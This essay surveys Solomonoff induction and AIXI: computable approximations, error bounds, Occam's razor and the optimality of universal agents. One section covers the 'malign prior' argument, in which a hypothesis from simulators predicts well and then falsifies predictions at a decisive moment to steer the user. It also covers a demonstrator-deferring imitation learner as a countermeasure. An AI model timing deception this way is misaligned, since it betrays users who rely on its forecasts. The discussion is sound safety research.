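The most direct way to approximate M's prediction is to run all programs for longer and longer and keep revising the estimate. The estimates converge to the correct value, but they can rise or fall along the way, and no program can compute how far they still are from it. A forecaster has to stop at some point. If a computable rule determines when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence that it fails to predict. Otherwise, as Sterkenburg points out, no algorithm can carry out the method.

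A safer course is to average over a smaller class of hypotheses whose mixture a program can compute. The bound ln(1/w) still holds for every environment in the class. The *Treatise* recommends context tree weighting, whose hypotheses are trees that specify which of the most recent bits affect the next one. There are 677 such trees up to depth 4 and 458,330 up to depth 5, but a single data structure gives the exact weighted average over all of them. The unknown probabilities in each tree add terms to the bound that grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, as for the coin with unknown bias. The bound does not cover data from outside the class, such as the sequence that Putnam's construction produces for this mixture.

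A larger class is not always an option. Hutter notes that if the class contains every distribution that a program can compute in the limit, no program can compute the mixture even in the limit.

The remaining approach is to train a predictor to be close to a mixture ξ, which is the case that Li and Teng study. Each training sequence comes from an environment drawn according to the prior, and a perfectly trained predictor would equal ξ. The gap of η bits between ξ and the actual predictor is also its excess logarithmic loss in training. In an environment of prior weight w, they prove that

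total squared error ≤ 1.097 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.097 is the value of e · ln 2/(e − 1).

If w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.001, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is 1,049. The bound is then about 1,172, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. Another of their theorems lowers this to 941, but the bound still depends on η/w. They also show that for a universal mixture, errors of order η · 2^K(μ) are possible in infinitely many environments. To keep the second term no larger than the first, η must be below about 0.00002 bits in this example and below about 10^(−28) bits for a 100-bit environment.

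This happens because training minimises an average. An environment with a weight of one in a million makes up a millionth of the training data, so even a large error there barely changes the training loss. For the same reason, the extra error is tiny on average. At every step, ξ's prediction is the mean of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current weights. The average squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their average squared distance to the mean, plus the squared distance between the point and the mean. The predictor's average extra error is therefore its total squared distance from ξ, which is at most η · ln 2, or 0.0007 in the example.

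Li and Teng think this contrast helps explain why large language models score well on broad benchmarks and still do badly in rare environments. A trainer can limit the error on a family of environments by giving that family more of the training data, but has to decide which family to favor. If the family gets 10% and η is again 0.001, the average error over the family is at most about 2.6 above that of an ideal mixture over the family alone.

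### Does simplicity do any work?

Hutter's bounds all fall as the weight of μ rises, so a user would like every hypothesis to have a high weight. As the weights can sum to at most 1, some compromise is necessary, and Hutter argues that 2^(−K) is the best one. Let v be a rival set of weights that a program can approximate from below. A standard coding theorem turns v into a code in which each hypothesis ν has a code word of about log₂(1/v(ν)) bits. One way to describe ν is to give a program for v followed by this code word, so

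K(ν) ≤ log₂(1/v(ν)) + K(v) + constant.

If the rival has a 200-bit program and gives μ a weight of 2^(−50), then K(μ) is at most about 250. The bound on total squared error is 35 with the rival's weights and at most about 173 with weights of 2^(−K). The rival's advantage in any environment is at most those 200 bits plus a constant. But there is no limit to how far weights of 2^(−K) can beat a given computable rival in some environments.

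Hutter concedes that this justification of Occam's razor is "more of a bootstrap argument", because the choice of hypothesis class already relies on the razor. The theorem also covers only rivals with short programs.

Sterkenburg raised a more basic objection in 2016 and restated it in 2026. The predictor converges because of dominance, which any positive weights provide. Even if a hypothesis with a billion-bit program had half the total weight, the total error would still be finite in every computable environment. The link with short programs also depends on how the predictors are described. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine gives short programs more probability, but feeding it bits from many other random sources yields the same set of predictors across all such machines. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to dominance as an explanation of good prediction.

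The best reply is that a useful bound must be small as well as finite, and its size depends on the weights. Putting half the weight on a single billion-bit hypothesis raises the bound for every other hypothesis by only 0.69, but a prior that systematically favoured complex hypotheses would give simple environments enormous bounds. Hutter's theorem shows that the weights 2^(−K) don't give bounds much larger than those of a rival prior, at least when the rival has a short program.

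I think this reply rescues less than it seems to, because "short" still means short on the chosen machine.

On another machine, the billion-bit hypothesis has a one-bit program, so 2^(−K) gives it half the weight. Only a weaker form of the razor remains. Weights on an infinite list of hypotheses must fall towards zero, so every prior favours some hypotheses over almost all the others. Up to a constant factor, 2^(−K) falls as slowly as any weights that a program can approximate from below. This makes it a cautious choice of prior, but gives no reason to expect the true environment to have a short program.

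### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff maintained that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction, and called his method a gold standard for real systems to approximate. The *Treatise* compares the method with perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves but is hopelessly slow, and it argues that a calculation that would outlast the universe is hardly better in practice than an impossible one. Yet in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion with an approximation.

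Sterkenburg answers that the standard gives almost no guidance. Unlike chess, which has one set of rules, M has a different version for every machine. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M under some choice of machine and limit on computation.

Neth argues that the two defences conflict. The defence of the free choice of machine relies on convergence. Any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their probabilities for the entire future converge with probability one. The reply to incomputability relies on computable approximations, but two of these need not dominate each other. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, to which the other may give a positive probability.

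Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and another gives weight ½ to the fair coin and ½ to "always 0". If the data are all zeros, the second predictor's probability that only zeros will follow approaches 1, while the first's stays at 0. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to the same data driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

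Li and Teng bound the average extra error in a similar conflict, where a predictor is within η bits of one machine's mixture but the test environments follow another machine's prior. With an invariance constant of c bits, the bound is of order c + 4^c · η. For an exact mixture, η is zero and the bound is of order c. With η = 0.001 and c = 10, the second term is about 1,000.

A defender could restrict the method to approximations that agree on which sequences have probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, although the method was supposed to detect every computable pattern.

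The most promising response is to give up universality and use a computable mixture. If two such mixtures both give the true environment a positive weight, both converge to it, and therefore to each other, on the data it generates. Someone who uses context tree weighting can therefore keep both convergence and computability, but has to defend the choice of trees by what is known about the data. Sterkenburg similarly recommends thinking hard about which inductive bias suits the problem instead of aiming for universality, since every computable method has such a bias.

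## What is left unprotected when only some predictions matter, or when the predictor acts?

Even with an agreed machine and unlimited computing power, Solomonoff's theorem bounds only the total error over all symbols, with each error weighted equally. It also assumes that the predictor cannot affect the data.

### Predicting only some of the bits

Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, and the first bit of each pair is arbitrary. If fair coin tosses supply the first bits, the whole sequence comes from a simple computable distribution, and the theorem applies. If the first bits follow no computable distribution, the theorem guarantees nothing, even about the repeats. Hutter (2009) remarked in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that any child would learn to predict the repeats, but that nobody knew whether M would.

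Classification has the same structure. A program might receive film files one after another, label each as black-and-white or colour, and then see the correct label. The films and labels form one long sequence, but only the predictions of the labels matter. Describing the labelling rule might take 100 bits, while describing a realistic distribution over films might take one million bits. The theorem then bounds the total squared error at about 347,000, and all of that error could fall on the labels.

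Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that M does learn the repeats if its predictions for 0 and 1 are rescaled to sum to 1. The result covers any pattern for which some program, at every step, either predicts the next bit correctly or abstains. The proof compares the programs that break the pattern at a given step with those that keep to it. Because a program can detect the break, we can cut off the output there and get a description of a finite string. Such a description has to specify where the string ends. Programs that keep to the pattern don't have to specify an end, and their share of the probability tends to 1. This last step uses an unpublished theorem by Steffen Lempp and three colleagues that 2^(−K(x)) becomes negligible compared with M(x) along every infinite sequence.

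Without rescaling, M can fail on the repeats, because its two predictions may sum to much less than 1. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues pick a number n and build a string bit by bit. Whenever an approximation of M shows that one continuation has a probability above 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each step uses up more than 2^(−n) of M's probability, so the process stops, and the two continuations then have a combined probability of at most 2 · 2^(−n) under M. A program can build the string from n alone, so M gives the string itself a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 100, K(n) is roughly 13 bits, and the two predictions sum to at most about 2^(−86), ignoring constant factors. Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which M's probability for the repeat does not converge to 1.

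Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public proof of the theorem by Lempp and colleagues. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's proof does not use that theorem, and it also gives the first convergence rates. If a k-bit program decides the pattern, the rescaled predictor's squared errors on the bits that the pattern fixes sum to at most order k⁴ · 2^(2k). For k = 100 that is about 10^68, compared with 35 for a fully computable environment of the same complexity. They do not know whether a bound polynomial in k holds.

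The sum of the unsquared errors can be unbounded. For some patterns, it reaches the order of log N/(log log N)² on strings of length N, for arbitrarily large N. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes only finitely many wrong guesses on the pattern, because each one adds at least ¼ to the sum of squared errors, which is finite. If a predictor instead draws its guesses at random from M's probabilities, its expected number of mistakes has no bound that holds for all lengths.

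The error bound is much tighter for classifiers than for patterns in general. For a rule that a k-bit program computes within a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the sum of squared errors by a quantity of order k³ · (log k)⁴. At 100 bits this is about two billion, times a constant that depends on the time limit. The idea comes from a method that chooses among 2^k candidate rules by following the majority at each input. A rule that disagrees with the majority moves into a group at most half as large, so after at most k moves it is the only rule in its group. The sum of unsquared errors can grow without limit, even for the rule that labels everything 0. It stays finite for a variant of M that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels.

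All these results concern patterns that completely determine a bit. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when a pattern determines only the bit's probability, as with labels that are wrong a tenth of the time.

### One error at the wrong moment

Errors can also be uneven where the theorem does apply. When the environment emits only zeros, M's probability for a 1 after n zeros is about 2^(−K(n)), ignoring constant factors. Most numbers near 2^1000 take at least 1,000 bits to describe, so at those steps the probability is below about 2^(−1000). But 2^1000 takes only about 20 bits, so the probability there is about one in a million. Hutter points out that such errors tend to zero more slowly than any computable sequence with a finite total. He expects the same of the rescaled predictor.

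These jumps matter when the stakes are high. Suppose a 1 would cost $1 billion, and insurance against it costs $1 a step. A user of M buys insurance whenever M gives a 1 a probability above one in a billion, which happens when K(n) is below about 30 bits. The user could therefore buy insurance on up to about a billion steps, even though a 1 never comes.

The bound on regret grows with the stakes too. For losses between 0 and B, rescaling the earlier bound gives

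regret ≤ 2BD + 2√(B·L·D),

where L is again the informed predictor's expected loss and D the total relative entropy. In a 100-bit environment where the informed predictor loses 1,000, the bound rises from about 665 for B = 1 to about 139 million for B = 1 million, the equivalent of 139 losses of the maximum size. If losses have no upper limit, the theorem gives no limit on regret.

A predictor can make a single serious error while using only a small part of the total error the theorem allows. If a hypothesis agrees with μ at every step except one, the data before that step cannot change its weight relative to μ. If it starts with 1,023 times the weight of μ, and no other hypotheses remain, the mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability of 1,023/1,024 at that step. The relative entropy of that prediction is about 6.9, while the theorem permits a total of 69.3 in a 100-bit environment.

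The error then eliminates the hypothesis. If the same weight is spread over several hypotheses that err at different times, each wrong guess by the predictor removes at least half the remaining weight, so these hypotheses can cause at most ten wrong guesses. This limit doesn't depend on how much loss each error causes or when it occurs.

### Could a hypothesis choose its moment?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), argued that the universal prior contains hypotheses that would exploit this. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) developed the argument at length.

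*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) restates the argument with two universes. A user in Predictoria relies on M to make important decisions. In Adversaria, another simple universe, life evolves and acquires enough computing power to simulate other universes. If its inhabitants want to influence Predictoria, they can run simulations that reproduce the user's data exactly, then alter the data just after an important decision. The hypothesis that the data come from such a simulation is computable. If it has enough weight, M predicts the alteration, and the user may act to please the simulators.

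Whether the rival hypothesis has enough weight depends on how its description length compares with that of the honest hypothesis. The honest hypothesis must specify Predictoria's physics, its starting conditions and where the data arise, while the rival must specify Adversaria's physics, its starting conditions and where the simulation is. Wyeth used to think that the rival had no advantage, and that if M did give the simulation substantial weight, its user should take it seriously too. He changed his mind because M has no built-in assumption that its data reach a predictor. The data could come from inside a star, so it takes bits to specify a particular sensor. The simulators care only about decision makers, which narrows down the location, so the rival needs fewer bits to specify it.

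Wyeth still doubts that the argument succeeds. It requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve life early and have vast computing power. Its inhabitants must care about universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with other simulators who want something else. The moments worth attacking also become rarer over time, because they have short descriptions and there are few short descriptions. Each such moment that passes without an intervention lowers the weight of the simulations, much as each further zero rules out one possible time for the first 1. But because K grows so slowly, Wyeth allows that the threat could affect decisions for many years. He guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

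In the comments on his post, one reader argued that the bound on total error protects the user. Another replied that a hypothesis with aims of its own can predict well on average, stay far below the bound and time its false predictions. The bound does allow this, as the hypothesis with 1,023 times the weight of μ shows. But the attack needs a large weight. If all the treacherous hypotheses together have a thousandth of the honest one's weight, they can shift a prediction by only about 0.001. The disagreement is therefore about the description lengths of the treacherous and honest hypotheses, and neither side has a proof about those.

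The first reader also proposed admitting only programs below a certain length and running time, which preserves a similar bound. This would exclude simulations that need a lot of computation, but the other reader objected that it would usually exclude our own universe for the same reason. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) holds that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. If so, changing the prior may not be enough to escape it.

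A different response is to change how the predictor uses its hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human operator. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose one of two leading hypotheses gives "sell" 0.9 and "hold" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The learner then sells with probability 0.2, holds with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

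As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. A hypothesis that changes its predictions at a decisive moment can then only trigger a request for help. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the learner acting also has an upper bound. The requests quickly become less frequent, but the demonstrator has to be available whenever one comes, and the learner aims only to match the demonstrator.

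### When the predictor acts

AIXI is an agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as an extension of Solomonoff's predictor. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A hypothesis ν now gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. A policy π is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far, and V(π, ν) is its expected total reward in environment ν. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

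Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all lower semicomputable environments ν.

Like M, it is incomputable.

The proof of Solomonoff's theorem still works for the actions that AIXI actually takes, so AIXI's predictions of their consequences converge to the truth, but the loss bounds do not carry over. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows why with two examples. In the first, the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step. There are two possible environments, both very simple, which differ in which action leads to which reward. Whatever the agent does first, it gets 0 at every later step in one of them. In a prediction problem such as weather forecasting, a wrong guess on the first day does not prevent the forecaster from doing well on the second.

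The second example works like a lock with 2^20 possible codes, where only the correct code earns a reward. Describing the environment takes about 20 bits. A sequence predictor makes at most about 20 wrong guesses in an environment of that complexity, because it sees the correct symbol after each guess. An agent that enters a wrong code learns only that this code is wrong. Whatever order the agent tries the codes in, the correct one could be the last, in which case its first 1,048,575 attempts fail. For agents, any error bound that depends only on K(μ) must therefore be at least of order 2^K(μ), rather than K(μ).

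Untried actions cause a further problem, because no data correct a false belief about what they would do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to build a prior that holds AIXI to almost any policy. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, discount later rewards, and rescale V to lie between 0 and 1. Let π be any computable policy, ξ a universal mixture and ε a small number. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. The new mixture is

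ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε). A deviation yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI will therefore follow π as long as the policy's expected future reward under ξ is above ε. With ε = 0.01, it keeps to a policy worth 0.02 even if another would yield 1.

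The same trick is nearly harmless for prediction. It reduces the weight of every hypothesis by a factor of at most 2/ε = 200, which adds ln 200 = 5.3 to the bound on D. It can do serious damage to AIXI. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is an exception, since later punishments do not affect its choices, and it does succeed at sequence prediction.

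Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies over a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits that determine when the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions. Averaged over all settings of these bits, the rewards don't depend on the actions, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

### Which forms of optimality remain

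AIXI is Pareto-optimal, as the mixture is for prediction, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Suppose a rival to some policy π does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. Then there is a history after which the two policies first choose different actions. One environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. A program can store a finite history and one action, so this environment is computable even if π is not. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

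AIXI also maximises its own weighted average of rewards, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed as a measure of intelligence. That result depends on the universal machine used to set the weights. Another universal mixture can put nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other. Under that mixture, AIXI scores close to 0, and any policy with a different first action scores close to 1.

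Stronger results hold for smaller classes of environments. Hutter reports that if a single policy eventually earns nearly the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, an agent that uses a mixture over that class does too. Many classes in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation, so that no mistake is permanent, meet this condition. The class of all computable environments does not, because that class contains both versions of the irreversible first choice.

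No policy can ensure in every computable environment that an agent's expected future reward eventually matches the best still achievable from its current situation. A weaker requirement is that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails even this requirement, but Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it on any reference machine by adding deliberate exploration.

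Leike and Hutter note that, to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to lose a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the criterion by falling into an inescapable trap where every action earns 0, because from then on it is doing as well as possible and its gap is zero.

AIXI's mixture covers only computable environments, and AIXI is itself incomputable, so the mixture excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the class to include such worlds, and its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. When the true universe is in the class, the predictions converge, and a group of these agents settles into an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong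 about actions the agent never takes.
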